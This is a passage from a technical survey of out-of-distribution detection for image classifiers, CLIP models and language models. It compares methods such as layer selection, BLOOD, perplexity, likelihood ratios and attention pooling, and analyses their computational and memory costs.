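| ViT-B/16, final layer | 30.7 | 37.4 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16, chosen layers | 16.0 | 45.6 | 35.7 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| ViT-B/32, final layer | 33.9 | 41.0 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 45.6 |
| ViT-B/32, chosen layers | 12.0 | 29.0 | 35.7 | 39.4 | 29.0 |

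The ViT-B/16 improved substantially on average, although it got worse on one of the scene datasets. The average for the larger ViT-L/14 moved only from 37.2% to 37.1%. With Pascal-VOC, a smaller dataset of everyday objects, as ID data, the ViT-B/16 improved from 40.2% to 27.0%. The paper calls this the best average, but its results show 26.7% for an existing method that also looks at parts of the image.

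### Different layers for different data

The best layers for one ID dataset are often not the best for another. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked all combinations of layers by their actual performance and found that the top 50 for ImageNet and the top 50 for Pascal-VOC had only four in common.

The best layer varies even more with medical images. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP models trained on medical images and captions. With one of them, UniMedCLIP, early layers were best for microscope images of cells (MIDOG) and middle layers were best for brain scans (OASIS), whereas the final layer was the best single layer in most of the ImageNet tests.

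They also found a weakness in the entropy rule. With fewer than a thousand ID images, the chosen layers depended on the number of histogram bins, and an unlucky number lowered AUROC by as much as 19.3 points. Their remedy is to average the entropy over five histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. AUROC, in per cent:

| | MIDOG, near | MIDOG, far | OASIS, near | OASIS, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
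| UniMedCLIP, final layer | 50.5 | 84.3 | 55.2 | 8.6 |
| UniMedCLIP, one histogram | 29.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| UniMedCLIP, five histograms | 54.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, final layer | 52.7 | 46.3 | 90.4 | 49.0 |
| BioMedCLIP, one histogram | 32.1 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| BioMedCLIP, five histograms | 36.4 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Using extra layers brings very large gains on far-OOD images, some of which score as more familiar than the ID images when only the final layer is used. In OASIS, the near-OOD images are CT scans and the ID images are MRI scans, so they differ in basic image properties. The near-OOD images in MIDOG are harder to detect because they show similar cells from other cancers and species. The best result on them was barely better than guessing, and with the layers selected by the entropy rule with one histogram, most OOD images scored as more familiar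 than ID ones.

### Different layers for each input

*Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) introduces Voyager, a detector that selects a combination of CLIP layers for each image. Voyager computes the scores of all layers once. A small network, the router, then uses the image's features to select up to nine layers, always including the final one. The indicator is the average score of those layers, and the deployed version also averages over five routers.

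The router needs example OOD data to train on. Voyager takes the names of the ID classes, finds other concepts at least two steps away from them in WordNet (a database of word meanings), and downloads photographs of those concepts from Wikimedia Commons. The router learns to pick combinations that give unusually low confidence for these photographs, and combinations that give high confidence for a few labelled ID images.

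On ImageNet, Voyager's average FPR95 was 18.9%, compared with 30.7% for the fixed choice of Meza De la Jara and colleagues. Part of this gap comes from Voyager's stronger layer score, which also uses parts of the image, and from training its router on OOD examples. FPR95 rose to 27.4% when the router was trained instead on synthetic OOD examples made from ID images.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reading better layers. De la Jara and colleagues say that the downloaded images are used only to choose layers, never as a score. But they also note that different combinations produce scores on different scales, and the final indicator is the raw score of the chosen combination. A router could therefore lower the confidence of any image that resembles the downloaded ones by sending it to a combination with generally low scores. It would then be acting partly as an ordinary classifier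 trained on OOD examples.

### When extra layers add noise

With ordinary classifiers, how much extra layers help depends mostly on the kind of OOD input. The BBAS experiment showed this within one method, and the same pattern appears in the results of Dadalto and colleagues and Gul and colleagues. Each cell gives two AUROCs in per cent, first for a detector that uses one layer and then for one that uses several. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, and from CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset.

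| Network and ID data | Detectors | House numbers | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, trajectory | 94.9 / 99.0 | 89.8 / 89.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MSP, Prototype Fusion | 93.6 / 98.9 | 88.8 / 87.9 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | MSP, Prototype Fusion | 93.5 / 98.7 | 86.8 / 88.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MSP, Prototype Fusion | 72.9 / 95.5 | 75.6 / 74.5 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | MSP, Prototype Fusion | 79.8 / 96.3 | 75.7 / 67.6 |

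Detection of house numbers improves in every row, by up to 23 points, but near-OOD detection gets worse in four of the five. These comparisons change the type of score as well as the number of layers, so they are weaker evidence than the BBAS experiment, but they support the same conclusion. An operator who expects faulty cameras or entirely different scenes has good reason to read earlier layers. For new classes that closely resemble the old ones, the penultimate layer alone is usually at least as good.

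CLIP seems to be an exception. Choosing layers by entropy raised its average AUROC on the near-OOD sets NINCO and SSB-hard from 68.1% to 75.7%. But CLIP was not trained specifically to tell ImageNet's thousand classes apart, so its final-layer baseline is low. Plain MSP on a ResNet-50 reaches about the same average on those two datasets, 76.0% in the OpenOOD tests.

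## Internal indicators in language models

The image networks covered so far turn each input into one feature vector and one logit per class. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers computes 4.7 million hidden-state values for a text of 512 tokens.

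A text classifier usually computes one logit per class from only the final hidden state of a marker token at the start of the text. MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distances then work as they do for images. A model that generates text computes a logit at every position for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. A detector for such a model has to combine these logits into one indicator. It also has no class means to measure distances from, because the model doesn't sort texts into classes.

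### BLOOD

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, designed an indicator for transformer classifiers that needs only the weights. They expected training to make the step from one layer to the next smooth for familiar texts, so that a small change in one hidden state causes only a small change in the next. Their method, BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), measures this with the Jacobian J, the table of partial derivatives of every number in the next hidden state with respect to every number in the current one. The indicator is the sum of the squared entries:

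φ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

With 768 numbers per hidden state, J has 589,824 entries, and computing it column by column takes 768 passes through the layer. BLOOD estimates the sum instead:

1. Run the text through the classifier and keep the marker token's hidden states.
2. Draw two random vectors, v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Compute Jv, the rate at which the next hidden state changes when the current one moves in direction v. Automatic differentiation gives this without building J.
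4. Take the dot product of w and Jv, and square it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 pairs of vectors and average the results.

The squared product equals φ on average. For example, if J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then φ = 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. If every entry of v and w is 1 or −1 at random, the squared product is 16 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/2, and 0 with probability 1/4, so its average is also 6.

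One version of BLOOD uses only the last transition between layers, and another averages over all of them. Neither stores any data, but both need a lot of computation for an indicator that uses only the model's weights. If each product takes about as much computation as running the layer once, the last transition of a 12-layer model takes as much as four extra forward passes, and all the transitions together take as much as nearly 50.

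Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight classification datasets that included film reviews, patents and newsgroup posts. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied corpus. Averaging their AUROC figures over the eight datasets gives, in per cent:

| | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Energy | 83.4 | 82.0 |
| BLOOD, all transitions | 75.0 | 80.0 |
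| BLOOD, last transition | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.5 | 90.0 |

Jelenić and colleagues conclude that BLOOD outperforms the other methods that need no training data. Their results clearly support this for ELECTRA, but on RoBERTa plain energy scores higher on average and adds almost no computation. The Mahalanobis detector, which does need training data, beat both versions of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

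BLOOD's performance also depends on how hard the classifier's task is. With ELECTRA, its AUROC on the patent dataset fell from 96.7% to 71.7% when the researchers kept only two of the nine patent categories, while MSP's rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. Their explanation is that training smooths the transformations of familiar texts, but a hard task also forces larger changes that make the transformations of unfamiliar texts less smooth. The classifier can learn an easy task without this loss of smoothness.

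On near-OOD texts, whether BLOOD beat MSP depended on how the texts differed from the training data. When the OOD texts were newsgroup posts on topics left out of training, BLOOD scored 61.6% on RoBERTa and MSP 69.5%. When the classifier was trained on film reviews and the OOD texts were Yelp reviews of businesses, BLOOD scored 62.7% and MSP 54.3%. But RoBERTa classified the Yelp reviews better than its own test data, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 94% against 88%, so an operator who cares mainly about wrong answers would not want those reviews flagged.

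### Perplexity

The natural counterpart of MSP for a generator is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of a text. For T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log pₜ)

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The detector can compute perplexity on the input or the generated text, and the logits are already available in both cases.

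Perplexity measures how predictable each token is given the ones before it, which differs from how familiar the text is as a whole. Ordinary grammar and stock phrases are predictable on almost any subject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to summarise BBC articles that often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. This stock sentence probably has a low perplexity, although it is useless as a summary. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles usually had a lower perplexity than those of BBC articles, so using high perplexity to detect the unfamiliar articles gave an AUROC of 42.4%, where 50% is chance.

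Text length also affects total log-likelihood. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the total is −46 for a text of 20 tokens and −461 for one of 200, so an indicator based on the total tends to rate long texts as unusual. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens, but Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts are then more likely to have a high perplexity. They also found that repeated passages lowered perplexity and that punctuation could change it a great deal.

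### Comparing two versions of a model

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, correct for general predictability with a second model. Many operators have both a general model and a copy fine-tuned on their own texts. The indicator is the likelihood ratio

p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A text that is predictable only because it is short or simple gets a high likelihood from both models, so the effect largely cancels. Relative Mahalanobis distance relies on the same reasoning, and here the base model serves as the background. The table gives AUROC in per cent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

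| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests of other kinds | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The 0.8% in the first row is due to length, since the newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review sentences. The ratio does worse than likelihood alone on text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings, whereas the ratio relies on OOD texts being ordinary language that the base model predicts well.

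The perfect scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because these OOD texts are easy to detect. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) had already reported scores of 99% to 100% on the same pairs of datasets, using distances between the hidden states of a much smaller model without fine-tuning. On the assistant requests, a hidden-state detector that was given the 150 classes of familiar request reached 98.2%.

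The ratio requires a forward pass through each of two models, so it roughly doubles the compute needed to process a text. Short questions can take more compute because the ratio may work better on a generated answer than on the question alone. For a model fine-tuned on legal texts, the ratio had an AUROC of 38.7% on general yes-or-no questions when computed for the question alone and 88.8% when computed for a generated answer.

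### Averaging the hidden states

Ren, Luo and colleagues worked with encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states over the input tokens to get one vector per text, regardless of its length. They did the same with the decoder's hidden states for the output. Computing the Mahalanobis distance then requires only the mean and covariance of these averages over the training texts.

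For the relative version, a background Gaussian fitted to the training data would be identical to the main one because there are no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted the background Gaussian to a broad collection of web text. For outputs, they fitted it to what the model generated from that text. They also tried a linear classifier that separates the training texts from the web texts.

These are AUROC figures, in per cent, for the model trained on BBC summaries:

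| | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Linear classifier, input | 99.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Hidden states detect news from other publishers, the near-OOD case, far better than perplexity does. However, the methods in the last three rows have an advantage because they use the background texts as example OOD data. The linear classifier usually scores highest, but the relative distance better reflects how unfamiliar a text is, and it places other news between BBC articles and dialogues.

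For an English-to-French translation model, relative Mahalanobis on the inputs scored between 79.8% and 96.9% on eight of nine OOD sets, while perplexity never exceeded 66%. On the ninth set, legal text, relative Mahalanobis scored 38.9%. That set's vocabulary overlapped the most with the training data, so the text may have been fairly familiar to the model.

### Attention pooling

Averaging hidden states across a text's tokens can hide what is unusual about the text. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and every familiar text has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1). An unfamiliar text has two tokens with hidden states (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

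*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The detector learns a set of vectors w₁ to w_M, and for each of them it takes three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of w with every token's hidden state.
2. Average these dot products, using as weights the softmax of the dot products multiplied by a constant β. Tokens that match w count most.
3. Subtract the value that the same procedure gives for the whole training corpus, and square the difference.

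Up to a constant, the indicator is the sum of the squared differences over all M vectors. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text in the example has dot products of 2 and −2, which give a weighted average of 1.93. A corpus of such texts has the same average. The unfamiliar text has dot products of 0 and 0, so its average is 0 and its squared difference from the corpus value is 3.7. With β = 0, all tokens count equally and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

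Setup involves extracting the hidden states of 100,000 training texts and training the vectors for 1,000 steps, leaving the language model unchanged. In the main experiments, the vectors contain as many numbers as a covariance matrix. Training can include example OOD texts but doesn't require them.

The paper repeated the tests of Ren and colleagues with newly trained models. The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, over four OOD sets for summarisation and eight for translation. The perplexity row uses the output, and all the other rows use the input.

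| | Example OOD texts | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Mahalanobis | None | 88.4 | 71.0 |
| AP-OOD | Only to choose settings | 98.9 | 74.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 99.7 | 84.7 |
| AP-OOD | Yes | 99.9 | 88.3 |

Attention pooling clearly helps with summarisation. Most of the gain comes from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where it scores 97.5%, against 69.0% for Mahalanobis. When example OOD texts are available, however, a linear classifier on plain averages is almost as good.

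In translation, perplexity did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* attributes this to sentences having few correct translations, so high perplexity suggests an unfamiliar input, whereas an article has many good summaries and perplexity is high even for familiar articles. But this can't explain why perplexity averaged only 46% on the same eight OOD sets in the original study. On texts about information technology, it scored 34% in the original study and 91% in the retest. The original model trained for 2 million steps and the new one for 100,000, with a different optimiser, so perplexity may depend heavily on how a model was trained.

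### Hidden states in a decoder-only model

Most large language models today have no separate encoder. They are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers both reads the prompt and continues it. *AP-OOD* includes a test on Pythia-160M, a small model of this kind trained on the Pile, a public collection of texts. The detectors read the hidden states of the input, and perplexity is also that of the input. AUROC, in per cent:

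| | 4chan posts | Company reports | Long-COVID articles | Clinical notes | Tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.1 | 48.3 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 35.3 | 54.7 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 97.9 | 67.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.3 | 59.4 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| AP-OOD | 88.0 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 99.1 | 86.7 |

Here the simple hidden-state detectors do worse than perplexity, the reverse of the result for summarisation. One likely reason is that the Pile covers so many kinds of text that a single Gaussian fits it poorly, although this should affect nearest-neighbour detectors less. AP-OOD beats perplexity on average, but almost all of its advantage comes from 4chan posts and company reports. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD missed 55.8% of the OOD texts and perplexity missed 59.3%.

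Research on detecting wrong answers gives another reason to compare hidden states with good output-based indicators. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information in a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions. They detected errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, but a hidden-state detector for unfamiliar inputs could also perform well on its own and still add little to the logits.

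The extra computation is small if the operator already runs the model. *AP-OOD* reports these times for a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, on the summarisation model and one A100 graphics processor:

| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 |
| AP-OOD | 6.6 |
| Reading the texts (encoder) | 28.4 |
| Generating the summaries | 34,940 |

AP-OOD adds 23% to the time spent reading the texts but only about 0.02% to the time spent generating summaries. Unlike an output-based detector, one that uses the input can also reject a text before generation starts, which saves far more time than the detector takes. Access to hidden states is often a larger obstacle than the added time. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids hidden states because many models don't expose them, and because reading them can add substantial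 overhead even in open models.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a large language model

For an image classifier, the training set and its list of classes define what is in-distribution. Neither works well as a definition for a large language model. *AP-OOD* lists three obstacles: developers often keep the training data secret, the data is so broad that texts outside it are hard to find, and training has several phases with different data. For example, a model may learn first from web pages and then from example conversations, and it is unclear which of the two distributions a prompt should match.

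One approach, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to take the fine-tuning data as the reference. A cooking recipe is then OOD for a model fine-tuned on legal documents, even if the base model was trained on thousands of recipes. This suits an operator with a specialised application, who knows the fine-tuning data and wants to keep other requests out. But the detector measures distance from the application's subject, so it may flag text that the model can handle.

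Researchers can also train a small model on data they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which studies language models through sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler components), trains a model that reads one character at a time on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories that should contain no typos. The researchers then put a single typo in each of a chosen share of the words in the test texts, so the typos are new to the model and the researchers control how far the texts depart from the training data. It is harder to be certain what is new to a commercial model, which has presumably read millions of typos.

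The text itself may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject and task as separate kinds of shift, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds changes in prompt style, tools and the rules a model must follow. A prompt can consist entirely of familiar sentences and still ask for something the model never learned to do. Input perplexity would probably not detect such a prompt. Hidden states might reflect the unfamiliar task, but the tests on summarisation, translation and Pythia did not check this, because they varied the source or subject of the texts and kept the task the same.

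## What the indicators cost at inference

A detector requires one-time setup before deployment, extra computation for each new input, and memory for the data it keeps while running, often on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the network. Setup can usually run overnight, but a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame for the network and the detector together.

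The multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition, is a convenient unit for comparing detectors. A ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion of them to classify an ImageNet photograph. Its penultimate layer has d = 2,048 features, ImageNet has K = 1,000 classes, and the training set has N = 1.28 million images. The last linear layer uses only Kd, or about 2 million, of the multiply-adds. The network's 25 million weights take up about 100 MB as 32-bit numbers.

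### Operation counts

The table gives approximate counts for one image, excluding the ordinary forward pass. It also leaves out sorting and comparisons, which add little for these methods. Stored data is in 32-bit numbers.

| Indicator | Extra multiply-adds | ResNet-50 | Share of forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | about K | 1,000 | under 0.001% | none |
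| GradNorm | d + K | 3,000 | under 0.001% | none |
| ReAct, ASH, RAS | Kd | 2.0 million | 0.05% | up to 8 KB |
| FOLD | Kd | 2.0 million | 0.05% | 4 KB |
| ViM, with D = 1,000 directions | Dd | 2.0 million | 0.05% | 8 MB |
| Mahalanobis, shared whitening | d² + Kd | 6.2 million | 0.15% | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis, shared whitening | 2d² + Kd | 10.4 million | 0.25% | 42 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | Nd/100 | 26 million | 0.6% | 105 MB |
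| Nearest neighbours, all images | Nd | 2.6 billion | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| Mahalanobis, class by class | Kd² | 4.2 billion | 102% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | one backward and one forward pass | 8.2 billion | 200% | none |

The two Mahalanobis versions give the same answer. The distance to each class contains a product with the d × d matrix Σ⁻¹, and code that follows the formula literally repeats this product a thousand times. The faster version takes three steps:

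1. During setup, find a matrix A for which AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, and store Aμₖ for every class.
2. For a new input, compute Au once, which takes d² multiply-adds.
3. Compute the ordinary squared distance ‖Au − Aμₖ‖² to every class, which takes Kd.

Step 2 is called whitening because it gives the training features equal variance in every direction. It works only because all classes share one covariance matrix, and it cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 670.

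SCALE can avoid even the small amount of computation needed to recalculate the logits. Because it multiplies all the features by one number, the detector can subtract the offset from each existing logit, multiply the result by that number, and add the offset back.

Detectors that read several layers can need very little computation or a great deal. The four stages of a ResNet-50 end in 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Averaging each channel over the image leaves 3,840 numbers, and comparing these with the class means takes 3.8 million multiply-adds. Computing the full Gram matrix takes about 206 million multiply-adds at each stage, or 822 million in total, though exploiting the matrix's symmetry halves this. The higher-order versions repeat this computation for every power. Storing the minimum and maximum of every entry for every class would take 22 GB, about twice as much as storing the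 penultimate features of the whole training set.

Box monitors need little arithmetic but can need a lot of memory. BBAS, the multi-layer box monitor, would form 35 clusters for a typical ImageNet class. If it monitored only the last convolutional layer and the penultimate features, it would track 8,192 ranges in each of 35,000 clusters, which would take 2.3 GB.

### Backward passes and kept activations

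At each layer, a backward pass computes gradients with respect to the layer's inputs and its weights, and each set takes roughly as many multiply-adds as the forward pass. ODIN needs only the input gradients, followed by a second forward pass, so it roughly triples the computation per image. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* uses the same rule of thumb, counting a forward pass as one evaluation and a forward pass with a backward pass as two.

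An indicator that uses the gradient of all the weights also needs the second part, for about 8.2 billion extra multiply-adds. Each image's gradient has 25 million entries and takes up 100 MB. Training software normally sums the gradients over a batch, but a detector needs a separate gradient for each image, so it has to use special code or process images one at a time.

Backward passes also increase temporary memory. During ordinary inference, the network can discard a layer's output once later layers have used it, but a backward pass needs most of these outputs again. The convolutions of a ResNet-50 produce about 11 million values per image, or 44 MB, so a batch of 128 images needs 5.7 GB for them alone. A detector that only reads intermediate layers can avoid this by summarising each layer immediately. The 3,840 channel averages take up 15 KB per image.

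### Setup

For most detectors that use training data, forward passes account for nearly all the setup arithmetic. Running 1.28 million images through a ResNet-50 takes about 5 quadrillion multiply-adds. Computing the covariance matrix for N images with d features each adds Nd², or 5 trillion, about 0.1% as many. If a training step takes as much arithmetic per image as three forward passes, a typical training run of 90 passes over the data takes 270 times as much as the detector's setup.

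Setting up a detector can take more storage than running it. Dadalto and colleagues saved the features of several layers to speed up later analysis, and estimate that this can take around 200 GB for ImageNet. The finished trajectory detector needs only class means and one average curve. An operator who needs only these averages can update them image by image and discard the features. Dadalto and colleagues also found that a hundredth of the training curves gave very good results.

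Park and colleagues measured setup and inference separately for detectors on ImageNet. FOLD needed almost no setup once its exponent was fixed. AutoFOLD, which chooses the exponent from ID images, needed orders of magnitude less setup time than nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis or ViM. This is consistent with the operation counts. AutoFOLD runs 5,000 images through the network and then tries 100 exponents on the saved features, which together take about as much compute as 5,500 forward passes, instead of 1.28 million. The measured setup times for the other methods exclude tuning their settings on OOD validation images, so the real difference may be larger.

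Training a small extra network can also be quick. De la Jara and colleagues report that Voyager's router, which chooses CLIP layers for each image, trains in about two minutes with less than 1 GB of memory. Methods that learn new text prompts for CLIP took 50.9 minutes to 7.1 hours and used 13.1 to 22.9 GB. The router trains on saved features, so the two minutes probably don't include downloading its 5,078 web photographs and running them through CLIP.

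### Published timings

The largest published overheads for these methods come from a timing study in *XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022). *XOOD* introduces a detector that records only the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer, which gives 2r numbers per image for a network with r such layers. One version, XOOD-M, computes a Mahalanobis distance from these numbers. The other, XOOD-L, feeds them to a logistic regression trained to predict the classifier's mistakes on distorted images.

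The timings in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* come from a different use of OOD scores. The method searches for the rotation, scaling or shear that makes an input score as most in-distribution, then classifies the transformed input. Each search evaluates the network and the score up to 60 times.

In the table, 1 is the time without a detector, except in the third row, where it is the time with the energy score.

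| Study | Networks and hardware | Batch size | What the study timed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglind and colleagues | ResNet34 and DenseNet for CIFAR, V100 | 128 | Classifying and scoring 10,000 noise images | XOOD 1.24–1.39; Mahalanobis 13.5–19.3; Gram 19.7–28.2 |
| Dadalto and colleagues | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, hardware not stated | Not stated | Classifying and scoring one batch | Mahalanobis 1.18 and 2.12; trajectory 1.15 and 2.15 |
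| *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* | Four small networks, RTX 5080 | 128, or 16 for 3D shapes, in its memory test | A whole search | Mahalanobis 1.03–1.40; nearest neighbours 1.04–1.26; ViM 0.99–1.04 |
| Park and colleagues | ResNet-50 for ImageNet, A100 | 256 | Setup and scoring, separately | FOLD close to 1; relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours much slower |

Small differences in these figures mean little. On 3D shapes, a search with MSP took 10% less time than one with energy, although both scores need only a few operations on ten logits. A gap of that size is probably measurement noise or a side effect of the software.

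### Why the same method has different costs

Depending on the study, a Mahalanobis detector adds 3% to the running time or makes the network 19 times slower. One reason is that versions of the detector require different amounts of computation. The original combined several layers and perturbed the input, while most later versions use only the penultimate features and don't perturb the input.

Berglind and colleagues attribute the slowness of the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors to large matrix products, but their timings suggest another cause for Mahalanobis. On the ResNet34, scoring 10,000 images took 20.25 seconds with ten classes and 28.02 seconds with a hundred, compared with 1.45 seconds for the plain network. Each additional class added 0.086 seconds on average. At that rate, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 account for less than one of the 18.8 seconds that the detector added to the plain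 network's time.

Matrix size is unlikely to explain the rest. The widest layer has 512 channels, so one product with the covariance matrix takes about 0.26 million multiply-adds, assuming the detector averages each channel over the image. The forward pass takes roughly a billion. A more likely cause is the input perturbation, if the timed code kept it. Perturbing the input separately for several layers takes a forward, a backward and another forward pass per layer, which could easily add up to more than ten ordinary passes. The multi-layer version in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization*, which leaves out the perturbation because of the compute it needs, added at most 40%.

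How a method is implemented also affects how much computation it needs. Relative Mahalanobis should add only 0.25% to a ResNet-50's arithmetic, yet Park and colleagues found it computationally demanding at inference. A class-by-class implementation would explain this, since it would need about as much arithmetic as the network itself.

A detector that needs little arithmetic can still slow inference noticeably. The Mahalanobis distance with shared whitening needs only 0.15% of a ResNet-50's multiply-adds, but Dadalto and colleagues found that it added 18% to inference time. Their trajectory score needs about 0.17% and added 15%. The two detectors had nearly the same overhead on all four networks they timed, which suggests that much of it comes from work the detectors share, such as extracting the layers' outputs. The vision transformer fits this explanation, because its narrower features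 mean less arithmetic per distance, but the trajectory method takes outputs from 15 points in it, compared with six in the ResNet-50. Dadalto and colleagues call their test a naive benchmark and expect that more efficient implementations exist.

Moving data often takes longer than calculating with it. XOOD's final distance calculation is small, since a ResNet-50 has 49 ReLU layers and would give only 98 numbers, a minimum and a maximum for each layer. But finding these extremes requires reading every value that enters those layers, which probably explains much of XOOD's measured overhead of 24% to 39%.

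Larger batches reduce the time spent moving data per image. Exact nearest-neighbour search has to read all 10.5 GB of stored features, whether it scores one image or a whole batch. At 1.5 terabytes per second, about the memory speed of an A100, this takes 7 milliseconds for a single camera frame, or about 0.03 milliseconds per image in a batch of 256. In a large batch, the search also becomes one big matrix product, which GPUs compute efficiently. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization*, nearest neighbours increased the arithmetic on handwritten digits by 63% but the running time by only 26%.

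Relative overhead also depends on the size of the network, because it is the detector's time divided by the network's. Nearest neighbours added 26% to a search that took 0.89 milliseconds per digit, but 4% to one that took 35.84 milliseconds per 3D shape. A percentage measured on a small CIFAR network is therefore a poor guide to the overhead on a large model. Milliseconds are more useful if the study also reports the hardware and batch size.

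### Storing and searching less

Keeping 1% of the training features cuts both the arithmetic and the memory of a nearest-neighbour detector a hundredfold. Storing the features as 16-bit numbers halves the remaining memory, to about 52 MB. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization*, adding a nearest-neighbour detector that already used 16-bit numbers raised the total size from 18.7 MB for the handwritten-digit network alone to 229.7 MB. On a larger network for ImageNet classes, a nearest-neighbour score using a subset of the training images took less than 5% longer than the energy score.

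A detector can also compare an input with only the training images of its predicted class. For ImageNet, this means about 1,280 vectors and 2.6 million multiply-adds instead of 2.6 billion. This saves no memory, since any class might be predicted. It also saves no time if the code computes all the distances and then ignores most of them, as the implementation in that study does.

Approximate search groups the stored vectors during setup and then searches only the groups nearest to the input. Suppose the 1.28 million vectors form 1,131 groups of about 1,131 each. Comparing an input with every group's centre and then with the members of the ten nearest groups takes 25 million multiply-adds, about the same as searching a 1% subset. This lets the detector use the whole training set, but it still has to store all 10.5 GB, and it may miss a true neighbour in a group it didn't search. The gain depends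 on the collection's size. FAISS, a widely used library for such searches, brought no speed-up on handwritten digits.

Memory is likely to be the first obstacle on small devices. The GPUs named in these studies are all desktop or server models, so their timings don't transfer directly to embedded hardware, but the storage requirements do. A device with 4 GB of memory cannot hold all the ImageNet features at 32 or 16 bits, while Mahalanobis distances need 25 MB, a quarter of the size of the ResNet-50.

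A detector can get by with much less if it learns from the inputs it receives. DART, introduced by Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, stores two average feature vectors, or prototypes, for each layer it reads. One represents familiar inputs and the other OOD inputs. For each batch, DART takes four steps:

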